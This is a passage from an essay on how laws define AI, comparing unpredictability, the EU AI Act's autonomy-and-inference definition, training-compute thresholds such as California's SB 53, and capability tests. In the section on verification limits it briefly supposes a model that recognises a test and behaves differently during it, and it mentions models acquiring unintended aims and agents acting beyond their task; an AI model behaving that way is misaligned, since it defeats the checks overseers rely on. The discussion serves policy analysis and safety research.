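The argument has limits, some of which Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes in its statement of the idea. It applies only where perfect play is out of reach, which excludes noughts and crosses, where a person can learn the best move in every position. It also covers only prediction without a machine's help. A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its calculations on paper. That is true, but the game would be over long before she finished, so Wiener's worry about understanding a machine too late still applies. A developer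 could get the answer sooner by running a second copy of the engine, but she would then be consulting the engine rather than forecasting its moves.

Chess also makes prediction look easier than it often is, because Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim was to win. Training, however, may give a model an aim that nobody specified. If developers are unsure of the aim, making the model more skilled does not make the outcome easier to forecast.

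The limit on what a chess program can do is also specific to chess. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice who can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board still knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The novice is right because the program has no physical means of doing so. An agent with internet access and a company's passwords does have the means to act outside its assigned task.

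### What the impossibility arguments prove

Some writers go further and argue that predicting AI is impossible in principle. They generally use three arguments, each of which proves less than people often assume.

The oldest reason is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It covers yes-or-no questions about what programs do, as opposed to what their code looks like, where the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem states that no algorithm can answer any such question correctly for every program. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) includes the example "Does this agent ever take an action outside its allowed safe set?"

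The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a checker can read any program and always report correctly whether it will do harm. An adversary could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, does harm if the report is "safe", and does nothing if the report is "harmful". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it may still be possible to prove something about one program or a suitable family of them. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network with fixed-size inputs always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could check it by trying every input. In practice this is hopeless, because there are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. The researchers prefer a filter that examines each output and replaces any that breaks a rule. This gives a guaranteed bound without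 predicting the model, provided that somebody can write the rule down, which is often the hard part. Running the model in a loop, as an agent does, brings the difficulty back because the loop may never end, though a cap on the number of steps removes it again.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that, for rules of the form "never do this", seeing a program break the rule proves it unsafe, but no method of checking can certify every safe program. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying that program as safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem in mathematics.

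He also generated 2.2 million random programs to measure how often ordinary programs cause this kind of trouble. Only 1.6 percent ever performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, a test lasting eight steps missed about 30 percent of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole collection, and a 128-step test missed none. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". The programs were tiny, and he does not present the figures as estimates for real AI agents. A model that can recognise a test and behave differently during it would be closer to the adversary's program than to a random one.

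The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls some systems computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting what they will do. As he explains in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, a 2024 interview with Reason, "to know what's going to happen, you have to explicitly run the rules". His standard examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A person can know the rule and the starting row completely and still have no quicker way to find the millionth row than to work out every row before it.

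For an AI developer, this limit on prediction is an argument for testing, since running the system is still allowed. The limit applies only to exact detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of cellular automata into larger blocks and found that the large-scale behaviour could be predictable even where the individual cells were not. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10^25 air molecules, where anyone can forecast the temperature fairly well even though nobody can follow one molecule past a few collisions. The blog post *Computational irreducibility and the limits to AI [Wolfram]* (2024) quotes Wolfram as saying that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" where prediction takes little effort.

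Still, overseers should be careful with the comparison to temperature. Averages are useful there because no single molecule matters, but an average of an AI system's behavior can hide one rare action that may be what overseers most need to know about.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

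This is the chess argument extended to everything, and it has the same limits. At most it shows that a person without a machine's help cannot predict every decision. She might still predict most of them, since two players of very different strength often choose the same obvious move. The proof also doesn't address rates or bounds. Yampolskiy accepts the first point. He writes that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-chance statistical analysis, and that Deep Blue's developers could predict it would try to win.

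He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof doesn't establish that, because a bound can hold even when nobody can predict a system's decisions, just as the chess program's moves are limited to the board. A superintelligence acting in the world might still get around a bound in ways no person had thought of. That is a serious worry, but it is about how well people can build barriers, which the proof doesn't settle.

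### Which causes belong in a legal criterion

Random sampling should not count as unpredictability in a legal definition of AI. A law that counted it would cover electronic dice and programs that shuffle songs, and a developer could escape the law by setting a model's temperature to zero, which would not make the model safer. Rounding differences should not count either, because a company could remove them with slower software and leave the model's behaviour otherwise much as it was. Repeatable outputs help investigators reconstruct accidents, so a law might reasonably require them for that purpose.

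A definition of AI based on superior skill alone would be too broad, because it would cover every good chess engine. Superior skill becomes a reason for oversight when developers are unsure what goal the system is pursuing or cannot limit what it can access. A definition based on interaction with other agents would cover the booksellers' pricing rules, which may interest a market regulator but would be strange to call AI. Change after release is a good reason to make developers repeat their forecasts, although they control most of that change and can freeze a system or test it again.

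Learned behaviour combined with open-ended inputs is the strongest candidate. Even after every reasonable effort, developers may be unable to forecast how often such a system will do something seriously harmful, or to guarantee that it never will. A criterion based on this would concern whether developers can predict or bound the rate of particular kinds of serious harm, not whether they can predict single decisions. It would exclude Deep Blue and the electronic dice, but would cover a medical chatbot until its developers could reliably forecast how often it gives dangerous advice, or could prevent it from giving any.

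## The case for defining AI by autonomy and inference

The most widespread legal definition of AI depends on how a system works, not on what its developers can predict. In particular, it depends on whether the system acts with some independence from people and infers how to produce its outputs.

The wording comes from the OECD, whose 2019 version described machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Under the 2023 revision, a system counts as AI if, "for explicit or implicit objectives", it infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The list of outputs now includes content, so the definition covers systems that generate images, which O'Shaughnessy had pointed out as a gap. The revision also dropped the words "human-defined", so the definition covers a system that has acquired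 an objective nobody gave it.

The EU put the revised text, with changes, into Article 3(1) of the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, used nearly the same words in its 2024 convention on AI, and California and Texas have versions in state law. The OECD only says that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness, whereas the EU made autonomy a condition. UNESCO's variant, which appears in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, refers to "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks".

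### Seven elements

The fullest explanation of the EU text is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the Commission first published in February 2025 and issued in their current form that July. They are not binding, and the Commission expects them to "evolve over time", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025). They divide the definition into seven elements:

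1. Machine-based: the system runs on hardware and software of any kind, including quantum computers.
2. Autonomy: it has "some degree of independence" from human involvement.
3. Adaptiveness: it may go on learning while in use, but need not.
4. Objectives: these can be explicit, such as a cost function the developer wrote, or implicit, such as a goal that people can only deduce from the system's behaviour.
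5. Inference: it infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Outputs: these include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
7. Influence: the outputs can affect a physical environment, as a robot arm does, or a virtual one.

Most of these exclude very little. An ordinary payroll program runs on a machine, has an objective and produces figures that determine what people are paid. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because the Act says only that a system "may" have it (paragraph 23 of the guidelines). Autonomy excludes only systems that people operate by hand throughout. Under paragraph 18, a system that needs someone to type in the inputs is still independent enough if it generates its output without a person controlling or exactly specifying it. The payroll program arguably does this.

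Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, argue that autonomy adds little to the definition of AI on either of two readings. If autonomy means running without human intervention, conventional software has it. If it means that people did not determine the output through rules they wrote, it means nearly the same thing as inference.

That leaves inference, which paragraph 26 calls a "key, indispensable condition". In the legal sense, inference covers how developers build a system as well as how it runs. They may build it with machine learning, which derives a rule from data, or with logic- and knowledge-based methods, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. Software is outside the definition if it only executes operations under "rules defined solely by natural persons".

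The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changes Article 3 only by rewording the definition of "safety component" and adding two definitions of company size.

### The borderline cases

The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line. The table adds whether a developer could predict what each system will do.

| System | The Commission's view | Could its developer predict its outputs? |
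|---|---|---|
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | AI | Yes, by following the encoded rules, though a large set takes effort to work through |
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | AI | Not for every email, but she can estimate its error rate by testing |
| Linear or logistic regression used to speed up or approximate an optimisation method | Not AI | Yes, exactly, once she has the weights |
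| Trained model that approximates clouds or turbulence inside a weather simulation | Not AI | Not in detail, but she can compare a sample with the slower physics |
| Trained model that predicts traffic to share out a satellite's bandwidth | Not AI | Only roughly, and less well if traffic changes |
| Database search, ordinary spreadsheet or sales dashboard | Not AI | Yes |
| Chess program using minimax and a hand-written scoring rule | Not AI | Not its moves, if it plays better than she does, but she knows its aim and its limits |
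| Average of past prices or of last week's temperatures | Not AI | Yes, with pencil and paper |

Both criteria exclude averages and database searches. The EU counts expert systems as AI even when people can trace every conclusion back to a rule, while the predictability criterion does not. The predictability criterion may also cover the weather and satellite models that the Commission leaves out, because nobody wrote the rule that training produced. Leaving them out may do little damage, since they rarely risk serious harm that developers cannot forecast, but the Commission's stated reason is that they only improve computational performance.

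The chess program is harder to place. Minimax looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed score. Its author cannot predict its moves, for the same reason that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict Deep Blue's. A criterion based on serious harm would exclude it because it can only play chess. The Commission excludes it because people wrote the rules and it did not learn from data. But the same is true of expert systems, and paragraph 39 of the guidelines lists "search and optimisation methods", which include minimax, among the techniques that make something AI. The 2026 amendments also add a code for AI systems "based on search and optimisation", for use when governments designate the bodies that check high-risk products, so some of these systems clearly count as AI.

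A similar problem arises with expert systems. Paragraph 39 counts early ones for medical diagnosis as AI, but paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

### Two nearly identical scorecards

The most contested exclusion is logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades. It multiplies each number describing a borrower by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^−z). People choose this formula, so only the weights come from the data.

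Paragraph 42 excludes systems that speed up or approximate long-established optimisation methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that this took systems based on logistic regression out of the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagrees, arguing in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the exclusion doesn't cover systems that make decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for public assistance. This reading is plausible because paragraph 45 contrasts adjustments that improve computational performance with adjustments to a decision-making model. But a bank would struggle to tell from the text whether the definition covers its logistic regression systems.

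Poretschkin and Naeven tried to make the question more precise by grading how much the data shape a system:

- Level 0: people fix the whole rule.
- Level 1: people fix the formula and the data set its numbers, as in plain logistic regression.
- Level 2: the data choose among options that people listed in advance.
- Level 3: the data build the structure of the rule, such as the branches of a decision tree.
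- Level 4: the data also determine the features the system works with, as in large language models.

They conclude that Level 0 is outside the Act and Levels 3 and 4 are inside. Levels 1 and 2 are unclear.

They then built two credit scorecards from records of 150,000 borrowers, to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. Both used logistic regression. For the first card, the researchers used a decision tree to set the brackets for income and other facts about borrowers, and an automatic procedure to select which facts to include. For the second, they made these choices by hand. The first card reached Level 3 and the second only Level 1.

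The two cards gave almost the same results. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the automated card scored 0.852 and the manual one 0.850. A borrower who had recently been one to two months late at least twice lost 28 points on the automated card and 29 on the manual one. A clerk could work out anyone's score on either card by hand, so a law based on developer unpredictability would cover neither. The EU definition covers the automated card and may not cover the manual one, although a refused borrower would notice no difference between them.

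This also creates a loophole in the law. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, a system loses its capability to infer if experts completely replace the brackets that the data produced. A lender could therefore redraw the brackets by hand and argue that its scorecard was no longer AI, with little effect on who gets a loan.

### Arguments for the definition

The EU definition is still easier to apply than one based on forecasts. Paragraph 61 bases the judgment on a system's "specific architecture and functionality", which its developer knows before release, so she usually doesn't need to run an experiment. Under developer unpredictability, the answer would depend on who makes the forecast, with what tools and how honestly.

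Similar wording in several jurisdictions also saves work, because a company can classify its products once and expect the classification to hold in most places. Litigation could change that, because the Commission's exclusions do not bind a court in Texas, and a judge there could read "infers" differently.

The breadth of the definition matters less than critics sometimes suggest, because classifying a system as AI triggers very few obligations by itself. Paragraph 63 says that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The Act bans a few practices, attaches heavy duties to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and requires disclosure for some others. This answers many complaints about over-inclusion, but it doesn't help with under-inclusion. If a benefits formula falls outside the definition, the high-risk rules don't apply to it, however much it harms people.

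Inference is also a reasonable proxy for rules that nobody wrote, which are one of the main causes of unpredictability. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) makes a similar connection when it contrasts AI with traditional software that has "predetermined outputs".

Autonomy and inference would be a closer stand-in for unpredictability if the definition excluded expert systems. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) reserve the term "AI" for software that nobody explicitly programmed and that is hard to interpret. They point out that this excludes an expert system that people can interpret, whereas the draft AI Act included expert systems by name. Their definition is probably better for safety engineers, who need to know where their usual methods stop working. It would be harder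 to use as law, because someone would have to decide how hard software must be to interpret before it counts as AI.

### Criticisms

One criticism is that the definition is circular. It defines an AI system as one that infers, and the Commission explains inferring as deriving outputs "through AI techniques enabling inferencing". The Commission can reply that the Act's recital 12 breaks the circle by naming the techniques, which are machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. That works, but it brings back the kind of list the drafters had tried to remove. The first draft of the Act, in 2021, listed techniques including general statistical methods and optimisation, and critics objected that it would cover a great deal of conventional software. A later draft replaced the list with recitals, one of which named logistic regression as machine learning. Article 3 of the final text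 names no techniques, but nobody can apply it without knowing which ones count.

Lawyers have also criticised the Commission's distinctions between techniques. *How many neurons must a system compute* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) argues that the basic computing operations the Commission is trying to separate are not inherently different. In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, Linklaters finds it odd to exclude mathematical optimisation when many AI tools solve optimisation problems. Training a neural network to reduce its error is an optimisation problem. Linklaters also suspects that the exclusion of physics-based systems depends on a subjective view of their purpose, not on the technology.

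The Commission's use of age is stranger. Paragraph 42 suggests that long-standing use can indicate that a system does only "basic data processing". Age alone is a poor guide to whether a law should apply. The algorithm that caused the outcry over British school grades in 2020, for example, used decades-old methods. A better argument for the exclusion than the Commission's is that people who have used a method for many years have a record of how often it fails, and can therefore forecast its errors. On this view, age is a rough measure of predictability. But the record applies only to the settings where people have used the method. An agency that has just fitted a regression to new data, to make a decision it has never made this way before, has no such record for that use.

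Paragraph 49 weakens the claim that nobody needs to run experiments. It excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they use machine learning. A developer generally has to build the simple version and compare it with the trained model to find out whether this exclusion applies. Read literally, the paragraph would also exclude a large neural network that performed no better than an average, although the network could still fail in ways that an average cannot.

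Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions authoritatively. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes one of the first cases to reach it, in which a Bulgarian consumer who had not paid his phone bills argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under the AI Act. A later Bulgarian reference asks whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). If the phone company simply applies a tariff, its developers can predict every bill exactly, and the calculation should also fail the inference test. The court may not reach that question, however. Smith (2026) wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that the phone case was still awaiting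 a decision and could not yet succeed under the article of the Act it relies on.

### Unpredictable circumstances

One US federal definition of AI uses the word "unpredictable", but to describe the circumstances a system works in rather than the system itself. In its defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress listed several kinds of AI. The first is a system that either learns from experience or works in "varying and unpredictable circumstances" with little human oversight.

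Predicting the circumstances a system will face is different from predicting what it will decide in them. Nobody can predict who will press the buttons in a lift, or when, but its engineers know what it will do after any sequence of presses. Conversely, the developers of a language model may know every question on the exam it will be given and still not know what it will answer.

The reference to oversight is also awkward. If a legislature used this part of the definition to decide which systems need human oversight, a system would stop qualifying as soon as its owner provided some, unless it could learn or fitted another item on the list.

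### Degrees of autonomy

The EU asks only whether a system has some autonomy. Researchers who study AI agents (systems that take actions such as browsing the web or running code) usually grade autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by what is left for the user to do. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At higher levels she becomes a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who steps in only when the agent needs permission or gets stuck, and finally an observer.

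Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a decision by its developer, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. The calculator agent's developers could predict everything it does, except which sums it will receive. A coding assistant that only makes suggestions has little autonomy, but its developers can't predict what it will suggest.

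Grades like these are more useful for setting duties than for defining AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and demands stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales to a ten-level one for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as an example of how they can provide a basis for regulation. The levels give some indication of whether a person could stop a system in time, which predictability alone does not.

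A legislature would have to choose its autonomy scale carefully, because different scales use the same label for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one, a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a user whose agent is already leading the work. Low autonomy doesn't guarantee good oversight either. *Defining AI Agents* warns that people who work with agents at the lowest level may rely on them too much, and a person who accepts every suggestion gives the agent more control than its official level implies.

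## The case for setting the line by training compute

Two engineers who count the operations in the same training run should get nearly the same number, whereas lawyers can argue for years about whether a scorecard "infers". Several legislatures have therefore written a compute threshold into law. They use it to identify frontier models, the term several US states' laws use for the largest general-purpose models, and to give their developers extra duties.

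### The laws in December 2026

Most of the American laws follow California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that can adapt to many tasks and was trained on a broad set of data using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

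A company that has trained a frontier model must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially changed one. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a floor of $100 million in computing costs, but it also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train on the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the think tank Center for Data Innovation.

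| Law or draft | Line (operations) | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Same revenue test |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Follows California's definition |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | A government decree sets the number |
| EU, AI Act | 10^25 | Developers can rebut the presumption |
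| Great American AI Act, a draft in the US House | 10^26 | Follows California's definition |
| Federal draft that critics attribute to Anthropic | 10^25 | Not introduced as law when reported in October 2026 |

Unlike the states, which use compute as the test, the EU uses it as evidence of a model's capabilities. The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026), and can try to show that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

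### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts. In a standard language model, each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, or four. With N parameters and D tokens, the total C is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's line and well below California's line of 10^26. To pass California's line, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

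Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those. If the same model used a tenth of its parameters per token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both lines. The formula also covers only the first stage of training, so a company has to add the compute used for reinforcement learning separately.

An inspector can check a developer's training compute figure against the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 25,000 chips performs 10^19 a second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 116 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that run costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million.

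### What compute is good for

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the fullest defence of using these numbers. Larger training runs had been producing more capable models, so compute gave regulators some idea of which models might be dangerous. It also had practical advantages over testing a model's abilities. Developers can count it, and they can estimate the total before they have a model to test. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups.

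A compute threshold also has the advantage of applying earlier than a test of developer unpredictability. Nobody can measure the gap between a forecast and a model's behaviour until the model exists. A law can attach duties to a large training run on its first day, as SB 53 does by covering companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use training compute as a first filter to find models that warrant notification and closer examination, and then to decide on safeguards using evaluations and risk assessments. They did not claim that compute measures danger, and they expected regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. Much of the evidence against compute thresholds since then is evidence against leaving the threshold unchanged or relying on it for everything.

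### The same result for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper places models and tests on a single numerical scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same test.

At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. If a model only just qualified as a frontier model in California, developers could train an equally capable one about 15 months later using less compute than the EU's lower threshold.

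The sixfold figure is an average, and it may not hold for small training runs. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as runs get larger. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A university lab might therefore gain much less than sixfold. This doesn't help legislators much, because the runs near their thresholds are large.

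Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading developer and the maker of the Claude models. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports, argued that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of capability.

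According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic was counting roughly what SB 53 counts. Read literally, California's law does not treat most of the Claude models released in 2026 as frontier models, although some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic is probably still covered by the law. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, noted that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having crossed the line, and one such model makes a company a frontier developer. But a company that kept every model just below 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53, however capable those models were.

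Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov, for instance, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for some models that he now thinks were probably below 10^26. This qualifies the claim that compute is hard to hide. Outsiders can see a data centre and estimate its total capacity, but they can't see how a company divides that capacity between training one model, running experiments and serving customers. To find out, a regulator needs the company's records and the power to check them.

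### Compute that the count leaves out

Distillation is the most obvious way around a threshold. A distilled model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than 2 percent of California's threshold, and would still reproduce much of the larger model's behaviour. The Center for Data Innovation lists other methods with a similar effect, including pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little.

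The count also stops when training does, but a model's abilities depend partly on how much compute its users pay for afterwards. A model that works for several hours can solve problems it could not solve in a minute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran agents with different compute limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit changed how difficult a task the agents could complete. AISI had already published results in March 2026 suggesting that modest limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks.

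The training total is the same whether a customer spends a dollar or a thousand dollars on an attempt. A legislature could add the compute used to run the model to the compute used to train it, but the developer would no longer know the total in advance, since it would depend on the customers.

### Raise the line or lower it?

Efficiency gains let developers train some capable models with less compute than the threshold, but cheaper hardware also lets them train more models above it. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 line in the US when no model on the market had reached it. Elon Musk's company xAI released the first model to do so, Grok 3, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

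The EU's lower line covers more models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Kaplan's disclosure is a reason for caution about these forecasts, because they rely partly on public estimates, and the estimates for Claude were too high. Even if the number of models above the line grows for years, some of the most capable models could stay below it.

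The growth worries David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In October 2026 he attacked the 10^25 line in a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic, and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later said the line was about a hundredth of the compute that leading models use, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports. Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, suggest the gap is much smaller for many leading models. Sacks still has a point about cost, since a well-funded start-up can afford a $14 million training run. A revenue test like California's is one way to spare such companies without moving the compute line.

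Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. The efficiency figures seem to support lowering them instead. The right choice depends on the law's purpose. If legislators fear a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, that ability is just as dangerous when ten companies have it as when one does. To keep covering it, they would have to divide the threshold by roughly six each year. If they mainly want to watch models unlike any before them, they should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

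Legislators also have to decide who can move the line. The European Commission can change the EU's number, and the AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's legislators considered a similar arrangement, but they replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers with annual recommendations from the technology department, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and only the Legislature can act on them. A delay of one legislative session matters a good deal when gains are sixfold each year.

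The state had reason to expect this difficulty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request, came out three months before he signed SB 53. It argued that fixed thresholds can miss risky small models and burden harmless large ones, according to *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) accept that smaller companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. In November 2026 the state published proposals for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the Legislature adopts them, the 10^26 line will matter less.

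### Compute as a proxy for unpredictability

Legislators adopted compute thresholds partly because they worried about abilities nobody could foresee. Rijo explains that policymakers and laboratories wanted the word "frontier" for a small group of systems whose novelty makes their risks hard to predict. In the 2023 paper that helped bring the word into policy, Markus Anderljung and co-authors warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A developer training the largest model so far has no model of that size to learn from, so it is reasonable to expect more surprises.

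But this argument applies only to the largest models so far, and a fixed threshold identifies those only for a while. In February 2025, Grok 3's training compute of 10^26 operations was unprecedented. The developers of the two-hundredth model of that size will be able to study years of tests and accidents involving earlier ones. They may still be unable to predict their model well, but not because it was trained with 10^26 operations.

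A relative threshold would stay closer to the original purpose. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a company would need to know its rivals' training compute to tell whether the rule covered its own models. Companies rarely publish those figures, so the rule would lose some of the certainty that makes compute attractive as a threshold.

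Training compute is also a poor guide to the other causes of unpredictability. Suppose a hospital uses one copy of a model to summarise letters, while a software company gives another copy its passwords and lets it run code all night. Both copies have the same training compute, but the software company has far more behaviour to forecast. Smaller developers don't necessarily predict their models better, either. A start-up that distils a medical chatbot may have three people to test it, whereas the laboratory that trained the original model may have hundreds. The companies with the most compute usually have the most people and tools for forecasting.

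The less-discussed parts of SB 53's definition are probably a better guide to predictability than its compute threshold. The law covers only models that learned from broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. These conditions roughly describe systems that combine learned behaviour with open-ended inputs, which makes rates of serious harm hard to forecast. They would exclude an enormous weather model and include many chatbots. The compute threshold then excludes most of those chatbots because they are small, whether or not anyone can predict what they will do.

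Training compute is therefore a fair proxy for a model's novelty at the very top of the range, but elsewhere it is a poor proxy for whether developers can predict what the model will decide. It is most useful before a model exists, when a regulator has nothing to test and wants to know which developers to question. SB 53 calls for those developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but it doesn't specify how much care they owe when they can't foresee the risks.

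## The case for setting the line by capability

Legislators use training compute mainly because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. Some people would rather base the law on capability directly. They think it should cover any system that can, say, help an amateur make a pathogen, regardless of how much compute went into it or how well its developers can predict its behaviour.

The argument is that ability limits harm. A model that cannot write a working computer attack will not produce one by accident, on a criminal's orders or in pursuit of its own aims. This inability is a bound, like the chatbot's missing connection to a pharmacy, so nobody has to forecast how often the model will produce an attack. Once a model has the ability, safety depends on who uses it, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work, which are all harder to check than ability.

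The case for setting the line by capability applies only to harms that take skill to cause. Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet can only do arithmetic, but it harmed people because officials used it to set recipients' budgets. The Center for Data Innovation, which favours a capability test, would leave discrimination and surveillance to separate laws on how people use a system.

### Capability in legislation

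The EU already has a capability test, although its compute threshold gets more attention. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as abilities at least equal to those of the leading general-purpose models. Under Article 51, the European Commission must add benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and other indicators when needed to keep up with the technology.

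The definition compares a model with other companies' models instead of naming a particular ability, so a developer needs to know what those models can do.

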